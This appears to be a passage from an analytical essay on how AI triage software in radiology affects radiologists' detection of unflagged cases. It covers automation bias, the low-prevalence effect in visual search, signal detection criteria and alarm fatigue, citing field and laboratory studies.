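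The radiologists came to accept flags more readily, rejecting about 30% of them in the first year and 12% by the second. The average rate at which they overrode negative results stayed between 2% and 3%. These averages are what one would expect if compliance grew and reliance stayed the same. But the median radiologist's override rate fell sharply over time, as did the rate at the 75th percentile, so some radiologists may well have come to rely on the software more.

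Overall diagnosis rates are mildly reassuring. Radiologists diagnosed an embolism in 10.1% of scans before the software and 10.3% after it, but the patient mix also changed, with the share of scans from emergency departments rising from 56% to 75%. The paper's abstract reports no change in mortality, but its table shows that deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, a difference of more than five standard errors. The later period included the pandemic as well as more emergency patients, so the mortality figures can't show whether the software was harmful or safe.

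The study has a bigger weakness as a test of reordering: for the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, too late for moving it up the list to help. The average time from order to diagnosis was 3.61 hours for emboli that both the software and the radiologist found, and 3.78 hours for those that only the radiologist found. This ten-minute gap is tiny compared with the variation between patients.

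Results for unflagged scans presumably took about as long to arrive as the late alerts, so a radiologist would have started reading most of these scans without knowing whether a flag was coming. The study therefore provides little evidence about the quality of reading on a list that software has already sorted, where the radiologist knows from the start that a scan has no flag and may have just read dozens of others like it.

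### How both results can be true

A large loss of accuracy on unflagged cases can go unnoticed in overall results. Suppose readers in the running example lose as much accuracy on these cases as readers in Nottingham did, 32 percentage points. With 2 unflagged cases in every 1,000 items, they miss 0.64 more cases on average. If flags raise the chance of finding each of the 18 flagged cases by just 4 points, readers find 0.72 more of those. The total found rises slightly, so the software appears to have improved reading, even though the chance of a correct diagnosis has fallen by almost half for a patient whose case the software missed.

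The best field evidence on mammography fits this pattern but doesn't prove it. Sánchez summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, even though AI support cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds, which include those that readers had missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it). This is strong evidence that the software did not make screening worse overall. But the figures cover all women in each arm, so they can't show whether readers did as well as before on cancers in the mammograms that the program scored as low risk.

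The kind of finding may explain some of the remaining difference. A large clot in a main artery is fairly easy to see once a radiologist looks at the vessel, with or without a flag. Interpreting a faint density on a mammogram takes more judgement, so a missing mark can more easily change the radiologist's mind. Radiologists also know more about a patient with a suspected embolism, because another doctor ordered the scan to investigate symptoms. If this is right, reliance on the software is most harmful in screening and with subtle findings, but none of these studies compared subtle and obvious findings directly.

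The laboratory results still matter because only the experiments both identified the cases the software had missed and counted how many of them readers found. The hospital study couldn't provide that count. Its results make complete deference to the software implausible, but a moderate loss is still quite possible.

### Reading before seeing the result

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends that readers reach their own conclusions before seeing the software's findings, as the easiest protection against being swayed by someone else's answer.

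His own experiment gives the idea little support. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists in Milan read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the program's ratings by one category without telling them. When the radiologists saw a wrong rating before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it after an initial reading, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. The two percentages also aren't quite comparable, because the first can include mistakes the radiologists would have made without any rating.

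Reading first probably gives only partial protection. It lets the radiologist finish searching before the software's result can shorten the search, but a radiologist who noticed a faint shadow can still decide, on seeing no flag, that it was nothing. If the Nottingham readers mostly looked at the cancers and dismissed them, reading first doesn't address the larger part of the problem.

The Milan researchers also suggest that readers record their first impression. This seems more useful than reading first without recording, because a hospital could then count how often radiologists withdraw a suspicion after seeing no flag, and how often those suspicions were right. But recording takes time. At a utilisation of 0.95, an extra ten seconds per item would lengthen the average wait in the running example from 95 minutes to about four and a half hours. A busy department would have to add staff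 or record impressions for only a sample of scans.

Showing radiologists where the software found something helped more in Milan. They followed wrong ratings about half as often when the ratings came with heatmaps, though the heatmap session was always last and they may have learned from the earlier two. Heatmaps are of little use for an unflagged scan in a triage system, since US rules don't allow triage software to point to a location.

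### Hiding negative results

A hospital could instead show only flags, removing signs such as the grey indicator. Many triage products already work roughly this way, although radiologists can still guess the result from the lack of an alert.

Reordering makes the software's result even harder to hide, because the order of the list reveals it. If a scan that arrived four minutes ago sits above one from this morning, the radiologist can guess which one is flagged. To hide the result, the worklist would have to show scans one at a time, without arrival times or marks. The radiologist would then lose whatever accuracy the flags add on the 18 true cases in the running example. They would also lose a correct hint on 882 of the 884 unflagged items, and would probably raise more false alarms.

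None of the experiments described here compared visible and hidden negative results on a reordered list. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Four radiologists acted as second readers of 220 women's mammograms and could see the marks of a first reader, either a program or another radiologist. The second readers found the cancer in 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it. The study had no condition without marks, so it can't show whether the second readers would have found more of these cancers without them.

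The same experiment suggests that second readers can sometimes correct more errors when they know whether the first reader was a program or a person. The researchers revealed this at random. Second readers who knew corrected an error in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% for those who didn't. They were also about twice as likely to correct a program's error as an equivalent human one. Most of that advantage came from removing the program's false marks, so it may not help patients whose cancer the program failed to mark.

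A hospital could directly test the effect of hiding the grey indicator by randomising whether it appears on unflagged scans, then having experts re-read them all. If the effect were as large as in Nottingham, the trial would need about 70 unflagged true cases, or around 4,500 scans at the rate in the embolism study. That is less than a tenth of the scans with software results in that study. Detecting a fall of 10 points instead of 32 would take about ten times as many scans, making the expert readings very expensive.

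One compromise is to show the software's result only when the radiologist asks for it. According to RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, Gommers and colleagues are comparing this with showing the result as soon as the case opens. If results were shown only on request, radiologists would read most unflagged scans without seeing them. But they would presumably ask mainly about scans they were unsure of, and a negative result is least trustworthy when a finding is faint.

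## Why rare findings are missed more often

Readers might miss more of the unflagged cases even if they never saw the software's result. In the running example, sorting lowers prevalence among the unflagged items from 2% to 0.23%. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures somewhat like X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of the pictures did. This effect differs from the vigilance decrement because people in vigilance experiments watch for brief signals, whereas a picture or scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on.

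In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much less willing to report a target when targets were rare. Small studies tended to show the largest effects, so the true average may be smaller than the published average.

Most of those experiments set the low prevalence between 2% and 5%, well above 0.23%. Mitroff and Biggs studied rarer targets in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, using millions of searches from a phone game in which players inspect luggage. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time and only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, and searching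 luggage in a game is very different from reading scans, so the 27% figure does not predict how often radiologists would find equally rare abnormalities.

### Stopping early and demanding more evidence

Rarity can make a reader stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence, as a missing flag can. Researchers call the first effect a lower *quitting threshold* and the second a stricter *decision criterion*.

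Readers have some reason to give up sooner when findings are rare. Suppose a reader has searched enough of an item to have found 80% of any findings, and has found nothing. At a prevalence of 2%, the chance that the item still contains a finding is about 1 in 250. In the unflagged pile it is about 1 in 2,200, so another minute of searching is only about a ninth as likely to turn one up.

In signal detection theory, each item gives the reader an impression of some strength, and the reader reports a finding whenever that impression exceeds a cut-off. True cases give stronger impressions on average than normal items, but the two ranges overlap. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ and measures how well the reader can tell true cases from normal items. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the averages. A positive c means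 that the reader leans towards reporting nothing.

If both kinds of impression follow normal distributions with the same spread, the best cut-off depends on the prevalence, p, and on the costs of the two errors:

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false report / cost of a miss)

c = ln(β) / d′

Here, a report is worthwhile only when the impression is at least β times as likely in a true case as in a normal item. Suppose a miss is 49 times as bad as a false report and d′ is 2.5. The table shows the error rates of a reader who adjusts perfectly to each pile.

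| Pile | Prevalence | Best c | Share of true cases missed | Share of normal items reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | 2% | 0 | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Flagged | 15.5% | −0.88 | 1.7% | 35.5% |
| Unflagged | 0.23% | 0.88 | 35.5% | 1.7% |

Sorting cuts this reader's missed cases from 2.1 to 1.0 per 1,000 items and false reports from 104 to 49. But a case in the unflagged pile is more than three times as likely to be missed, although the reader is no worse than before at telling cases from non-cases.

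A stricter criterion can therefore be rational. If the reader kept c at 0 for the unflagged items, then per 1,000 items they would find half a case more and make 78 more false reports, or about 157 for each extra case. That may be too many if each false report leads to a biopsy, but acceptable if it leads to a second look by a colleague. If a miss were 441 times as bad as a false report, 0 would be the best criterion for the unflagged items.

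The missing flag and the low prevalence of the unflagged pile are the same piece of information, so a reader should allow for it only once. A reader who is used to seeing few findings, and also discounts a faint shadow because it has no flag, would demand evidence 81 times as strong as before sorting, instead of 9 times. In this example, they would miss 69% of the unflagged cases. Nobody has shown that readers do this, but the mistake would be easy to make.

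### Slips of response

In *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) gradually raised and lowered target prevalence during the experiment. When targets became rarer, volunteers adopted a stricter criterion and answered "absent" more quickly, but d′ did not change. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence affects both the criterion and the quitting threshold, because a change in the criterion alone would not explain the quicker answers.

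Some of the misses also have a less worrying explanation. After hundreds of "absent" answers in a row, a volunteer may press the same key again and notice the target a moment too late. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* with 20 young adults who looked for a tool among other objects. Half of them could press a key during the next picture to reverse their last answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the average error rates of the group without that key.

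| Prevalence | Misses, no corrections allowed | Misses, after corrections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Before corrections, the second group had missed 27% of targets at the lowest prevalence, so the volunteers noticed most of those slips themselves. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence doesn't affect errors when people can correct them. That is a strong conclusion to draw from ten people. Misses still rose from 4% to 10%, and a real effect of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance in such a small sample.

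The d′ and c columns show a limit of the signal-detection method. They look exactly like the result of a stricter criterion, yet many of the errors behind them were slips of the finger. Giving up the search early produces a similar pattern, because someone who looks at less of the picture finds fewer targets and also has fewer chances to mistake something else for one. A rise in c is therefore evidence that people report less, but not of why. (The d′ values are also rough, since each row rests on fewer than ten false alarms.)

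Slips probably explain few misses in radiology. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while the volunteers in their study answered in under 3 seconds. Slips may be more likely where software drafts the report. In the Singapore study, where it did, radiologists finished the typical "normal" X-ray in 12 seconds.

Eye-tracking suggests that early stopping and a strict criterion both matter in radiology. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, radiologists who missed a cancer had never looked at the area around it in more than a third of cases. In the rest, they presumably looked but either failed to recognise the cancer or dismissed it.

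### Mammograms hidden in ordinary work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session of about three hours.

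The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They wrongly reported 20% of the normal mammograms as abnormal in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were clearly visible to someone who expected cancer.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that low motivation can't explain the extra misses in the clinic, because radiologists should have been more motivated there, where they believed the patients were real. But a false report in the laboratory has no consequences for patients, since nobody has to return for more tests. In the formula for β, this and the laboratory's high prevalence both lower the threshold for reporting, and the study can't separate their effects.

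A stricter criterion also doesn't fully explain the results. Under the normal-distribution model, a change in c large enough to raise misses from 12% to 30% should have cut false reports from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. The radiologists may have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, or interruptions may have made their reading worse, but 50 normal mammograms are too few to settle this.

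In a 2003 laboratory study, David Gur and colleagues varied the prevalence and found no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy, a result Fleck and Mitroff cite in support of their own view. Gur's team measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen normal one. That chance doesn't depend on where the reader sets the cut-off. In the example with a d′ of 2.5, the AUC is 0.96 in every pile, while the share of true cases missed ranges from 1.7% to 35.5%.

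The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Evans and colleagues explain that Gur's team reanalysed its data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings changed with prevalence, in a way that fits a change of criterion. Gur's results are good evidence that radiologists don't lose the ability to recognise disease when it is rare. But patients depend on what the radiologist reports, which the AUC does not measure.

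The prevalence effect may also depend on how often readers learn that they were wrong. Caruso and colleagues found a larger change of criterion in experiments where people learned after each picture whether they were right. When prevalence is low, that feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. In two of the studies they describe, on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells, the prevalence effect disappeared without feedback. Radiologists seldom get immediate feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect in practice. But the effect doesn't require feedback, because Fleck and Mitroff gave their volunteers none and still recorded a miss rate of 31%.

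### How the triage threshold changes each pile

When a department sets the software's threshold, it also determines how common findings are in each pile. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) calculated the consequences for 114,229 screening mammograms from one American institution, of which 864 showed cancer. They scored each mammogram's risk with Mirai, an open-source program, and simulated clearing those below a threshold. The last column of the table shows how many cancers radiologists missed when they originally read the mammograms, without any sorting.

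| Threshold | Pile | Mammograms | Cancers | Prevalence | Cancers originally missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Lower | 41,127 | 49 | 0.12% | 19 (39%) |
| 0.05 | Upper | 73,102 | 815 | 1.1% | 129 (16%) |
| 0.20 | Lower | 85,220 | 223 | 0.26% | 82 (37%) |
| 0.20 | Upper | 29,009 | 641 | 2.2% | 66 (10%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 doubles the prevalence in both piles. The upper pile then has a higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening, and Bernstein and colleagues expect radiologists to find some that they would otherwise have missed. They don't know how many, so they try assumptions from 10% to 70%. If radiologists found 30% of the previously missed cancers in the upper pile, a department could clear about 36% of mammograms without missing more cancers overall.

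No radiologist read a sorted pile for this study, so the extra detection is an assumption. The researchers say testing it would require radiologists to read the same images without the software and then at several thresholds. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says related projects are under way.

The last column bears more directly on unflagged cases. Radiologists had read all these mammograms at the same overall prevalence, yet at a threshold of 0.20 they had missed 37% of the cancers in the lower pile and 10% of those in the upper one. Cancers with low scores were evidently harder for people to detect too, which the running example left open. A department that sorts its work therefore gives its hardest cases the lowest prevalence. Some of the missed cancers may not have been visible at all, because the researchers counted a cancer as missed if a doctor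 diagnosed it within a year of a normal reading.

Radiologists still read the lower pile under reordering, so the same reasoning that predicts extra detection in the upper pile predicts lost detection in the lower one. At a threshold of 0.20, the assumed 30% gain amounts to 20 more cancers. Radiologists had originally found 141 cancers in the lower pile, so finding 14% fewer there would cancel the gain.

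### When readers meet a separate pile

Reordering doesn't always create a separate pile of unflagged items. When items arrive continuously, a reader who opens flagged items as they come in reads them mixed in with the unflagged ones. In the running example, about one item in nine is flagged, so on average only seven or eight unflagged items separate two flagged ones. The reader still sees a true case about once every 50 items, as before the software.

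Unflagged scans form a separate pile when work has built up. A radiologist who starts the morning with 100 unread scans and a sorted list will read about 12 flagged scans first, with about two true cases among them. The remaining 88 contain 0.2 true cases on average, so on most mornings there would be no true case after the first hour. The same happens when a department leaves routine scans for the end of the day, or when one radiologist reads the flagged scans and another reads the rest, in which case findings are always rare for the second radiologist.

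Mixing flagged and unflagged items may not fully protect the unflagged ones. If readers can see the flag, they can expect different things of flagged and unflagged items even when the two alternate. A reader who adjusted these expectations perfectly would have the error rates in the table of best criteria, and mixing would then help only with errors that come from habit, such as slips and a generally hurried search. The results from the phone game also suggest that people adjust to the rarity of each type of target separately, so a reader who often sees large clots may still be unprepared for a small one that software seldom flags.

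None of these studies compared mixed and separate reading on a list that software had sorted. The Evans experiment comes closest to showing how much a separate pile could matter, but it compared prevalences of 1% and 50%, a much wider gap than 0.23% to 2%.

### Keeping detection up

Making people search more carefully has mostly failed to stop them from missing rare items more often. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, split each search into smaller parts, but this did not help. Other teams have tried forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the picture they had not looked at, but neither method removed the effect.

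Temporarily raising the prevalence works better. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tested seven remedies in 2007, and only one increased detection. That remedy was a short run of pictures in which targets were common and volunteers learned after each answer whether they were right. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it made people more willing to report a target.

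*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared such a burst with known targets scattered through the work. In the study, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 pictures, 10% of which contained a T. Some students also saw a burst of 50 extra pictures, half with a T. The others saw 50 extra pictures scattered among the 250, all with a T. Students got feedback only on the extra pictures. Both methods raised detection on the original 250 by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The students also took longer to answer "absent", averaging 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76.

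The benefit was narrow, however. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved mainly on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra pictures. Eye-tracking suggested that the extra targets drew students' eyes towards similar shapes but didn't make them inspect more of the picture. If a hospital inserted obvious cancers into the unflagged pile, its radiologists might therefore get better at finding obvious cancers, most of which the software flags anyway. Inserting past cases that the software missed would probably be more useful.

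Airports already test their screeners with a system called threat image projection. Software adds a fictitious weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, and a screener who detects it learns immediately that it was a test. Managers use the results to decide who needs more training. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use inserted mammograms to check how many cancers their radiologists miss. A department would then have known answers, which it usually lacks for unflagged items, but only for the kinds of case it chose to insert.

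Inserting cases in a clinic takes careful preparation and extra reading time. Evans and colleagues had to invent patient names and numbers, supply plausible histories and block each case from any official report. In the running example, restoring the unflagged pile to a prevalence of 2% would require 16 inserted cases for every 884 unflagged items. At 5 minutes each, they would add only 1.6% to the work, but at a utilisation of 0.95 that would lengthen the average wait for unflagged items from 107 minutes to about 156. A busy department would have to add staff for the extra reading or accept a smaller rise in prevalence.

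Inserted cases may also be no better than having two people read everything. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that they did not improve sensitivity over double reading in a simulated breast screening task. Double reading is a high standard because it takes about twice as much reader time, and the result doesn't rule out that inserted cases help someone who reads alone.

Mixing flagged and unflagged scans adds no reading, but it can delay the scans that sorting was meant to speed up. If the radiologist with 100 scans spread the 12 flagged ones evenly through the list, the flagged scans would wait about four hours on average at 5 minutes per scan, instead of half an hour. A department could avoid most of that delay by having every radiologist read both kinds of scan and take new flagged scans first as they arrive. No radiologist would then spend a whole shift on the unflagged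 backlog, and each would see findings more often while working through it.

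## How false alarms affect attention to everything else

More than five in six flags in the running example are false. So far these false flags have mattered mainly because they delay other items, but they could also change how people read the items that get no flag. Reviewers who spend time ruling out false flags have less time for everything else. Seeing many false flags may also make reviewers trust the software less overall, and so rely on it less when it raises no flag.

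Most of the evidence comes from hospital monitors, which have long produced far more alarms than staff can use. The equivalent of an unflagged item is a patient whose monitor is quiet while nurses deal with other patients' alarms.

### Three meanings of alarm fatigue

People use the term *alarm fatigue* to mean the large number of alarms that staff hear, the slower or weaker response that may follow, or the harm to patients that may result. Evidence for one is not evidence for the next, because staff on a noisy ward can still respond quickly, and a slow response to an alarm that needed no action harms nobody. In this section, the term means only the slower or weaker response.

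The scoping review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* set out to propose a common definition of alarm fatigue because the field lacked one. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, there is also no agreed way to measure it, and nobody knows how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. Some teams use questionnaires. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, 70 nurses at a German university hospital answered 27 questions, and scores did not differ significantly between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. With so few nurses, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Questionnaires also record how nurses feel about alarms, which may not match how fast they respond.

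A widely publicised death in 2010 illustrates the third meaning. As Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recount in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, the patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The alarms had, in effect, flagged this patient. But if a patient deteriorates without setting off an alarm while the nurses answer false ones elsewhere, investigators have no record of ignored alarms to lead them to the cause.

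### Time spent on false flags

Suppose all 1,000 items in the running example are waiting when the reviewer starts work, and each takes 5 minutes. Before opening any unflagged items, the reviewer spends 90 minutes on the 18 flagged true cases and 490 minutes, enough to fill a working day, on the 98 false flags.

A person had to read those 98 items anyway, so moving them forward adds work only if a flag makes a normal item slower to read. That seems likely, because the reader has to search for whatever the software might have detected and make sure it isn't there. At a utilisation of 0.95, the reviewer has about 263 spare minutes for every 1,000 items. If each false flag took 2.7 minutes longer than an ordinary item, the false flags would use up that time and the backlog would grow without limit.

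In practice the reviewer would probably hurry. Suppose each false flag takes 8 minutes instead of 5, and the reviewer makes up the difference by spending 20 seconds less on each unflagged item. That is a fairly small loss from a 5-minute reading, but a large one for a chest X-ray that normally takes 2 minutes.

### How nurses respond to monitors that are usually wrong

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, for 31 days in 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. The researchers calculated a rate of 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists then reviewed 12,671 alarms that signaled one of six abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% false.

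Even among the 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. These figures measure exposure to alarms and the alarms' accuracy, but they don't show whether anyone responded more slowly as a result.

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues timed nurses' responses to alarms at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They put cameras in the rooms of 40 patients and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as non-actionable if it was wrong, or if it was right but required no treatment or consultation. By that standard, 87.1% of the alarms about a patient's condition were non-actionable in intensive care and 99.0% on an ordinary ward.

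The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. The table shows how many minutes passed before a nurse had responded in person to half of these alarms, and to 90% of them.

| Non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the past two hours | Intensive care, half | Intensive care, 90% | Ward, half | Ward, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
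| 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, nurses were generally slower to respond after many useless alarms. On the ward, the typical response was no slower after 80 alarms than after 10, but the slowest responses took more than twice as long. Similarly, the median wait in a reordered queue can look acceptable while a few items wait a very long time.

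Alarm fatigue is one of several things that could explain these results. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for how busy the nurse was or how ill the child was, and the bottom row is based on only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. A nurse who has visited a kicking baby several times may also be right to expect another false reading. If only one ward alarm in a hundred needs action, a slow response is often a sensible use of time.

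The researchers also counted alarms from a patient and timed responses to that same patient, so their results can't show whether a noisy monitor in one room leads a nurse to neglect the child next door, whose monitor is silent. The same team later filmed a larger group. The average response took more than 10 minutes and fewer than 1% of the alarms were actionable, according to *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary from AHRQ, the US health research agency.

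Staff seem to keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms even when alarms are frequent. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. By the study's estimates, 100 additional alarms an hour would add less than a second to the first figure and about 21 seconds to the second. Confirming an alarm only means pressing a button, so these times are little evidence of how well anyone assessed the patient. If worklists follow the same pattern, though, false flags would affect the review of urgent flagged items least and the review of lower-ranked items more.

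*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* is a scoping review of 48 studies of alerts from wearable sensors, 30 of which report mainly negative effects. In a few of them, hospitals deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had exhausted the nurses. Patients whom those alarms would have flagged then go unflagged.

### Too much work or too many repeats

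Doctors also ignore most of the reminders that appear in electronic health records. There are two common explanations. One is *cognitive overload*, which means doctors have too much to deal with to pick out the useful reminders. The other is *desensitisation*, which means they stop noticing a reminder they have seen many times. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations with records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who received about 1.27 million reminders for care such as vaccinations and screening tests.

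The table splits the clinicians at the median of each measure and shows what share of reminders they accepted.

| Measure | Clinicians above the median | Clinicians below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per patient encounter | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year | 17.0% | 25.4% |
| Patient encounters per year | 21.8% | 20.6% |

After adjustment for other factors, each additional reminder per encounter was associated with a 30% drop in acceptance, and each 5-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% drop. The number of encounters made no detectable difference. Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders from the month they first appeared and did not find the steady decline in acceptance that desensitisation would predict.

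The study doesn't rule out an effect of time pressure. It measured work by the year, so a doctor who rushes through 30 patients one day a week counts as having a light workload. It also compared averages for different clinicians, and those who got more reminders per encounter may have had patients for whom more of the reminders were inappropriate. The finding on repeats is more useful because it points to a kind of alert that software can leave out. The equivalent in radiology would be flagging the same already reported abnormality on every follow-up scan.

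### Answering as often as the alarm is right

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from that of workload. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that the share of alarms most volunteers answered roughly matched the share that were true, a pattern psychologists call *probability matching*. If three quarters of the alarms were true, these volunteers answered about three quarters of all alarms.

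Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers all of them is right 75% of the time. Someone who answers a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), because they ignore some true alarms and answer some false ones. Matching gets worse as alarms become less reliable. In the running example, a reviewer who took seriously a random 15.5% of the flags would catch about 3 of the 18 flagged cases.

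Radiologists are better placed than these volunteers because they have to open every flagged scan and can see whether the flag is right. But the share of flagged scans they search carefully may drift towards the share of flags that turn out to be true. Anyone who treated unflagged items the same way would search about one in 442 carefully and almost certainly miss both cases. Bliss and colleagues studied responses to alarms, so their results don't show whether people behave this way when there is no alarm.

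### Whether distrust makes people check more

In principle, a reviewer should decide how much to trust a flag separately from how much to trust the absence of one. Suppose the software's specificity fell from 90% to 60%, so that it raised 392 false flags per 1,000 items instead of 98. The share of flags that are true would fall from 15.5% to 4.4%, which is a good reason to comply with flags less readily. But 99.66% of the unflagged items would still be free of the finding, compared with 99.77% before, so the reviewer would have almost no new reason to doubt the absence of a flag.

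Reviewers who are tired of false flags may come to distrust the software in general, including when it leaves an item unflagged. They may then go back to reading unflagged items as carefully as if the software weren't there, which could help them catch cases that it misses. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* quotes a clinician who described ineffective alerts in a similar way: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

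In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006, published as a journal article in 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and each of the other three had an aid that spoke when it detected a failure. One aid was always right. Another caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, and the third missed 32 of the 40 failures but never raised a false alarm. The students knew which kind of aid they had.

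| Aid | Joystick error before any alarm or failure | Response time after a correct alarm | d′ for gauge failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 0.91 s | 3.03 |
| Always right | 98 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 243 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 182 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

(The response time for the group without an aid comes from the matching trials. Dixon and colleagues print the first two joystick errors the other way round, but that contradicts their statement that the perfect aid may have improved performance.)

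The aid with many false alarms never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid raised an alarm. But even when there was no alarm, they steered far worse than students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students kept checking the gauge, so false alarms reduce reliance too. The aid that missed failures reduced only reliance, since the students still responded quickly to its alarms. An earlier flight simulation by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, supports the inference. According to Dixon's team, eye-tracking showed that frequent false alarms drew people's gaze towards the raw data and away from their other tasks.

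But students whose aid gave many false alarms may have watched the gauge to get ready for an alarm that was almost certain to come. The alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always within 12 seconds of the start. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because these students decided more slowly than the others once the alarm sounded. They also suggest that the frequent sounds were themselves distracting, which would worsen steering without any extra checking.

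More importantly, this group had no missed failures to catch, so the experiment can't show that checking prompted by distrust finds anything. The group whose aid missed most failures provides better evidence that checking can work. These students caught 95% of the failures their aid missed, while the Nottingham readers found only 39% of the cancers their program missed. But the students knew in advance that the aid missed failures, and a red or green screen told them after every trial whether they had been right. A radiologist using software that misses one case in ten gets neither the warning nor the immediate feedback.

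Even if distrust protects unflagged cases, a small drop in detection among flagged cases would cancel a large gain among unflagged ones, because there are 18 flagged cases for every 2 unflagged. In the experiment, students whose aid gave many false alarms took four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as students with the perfect aid, and they detected failures less accurately than students with no aid.

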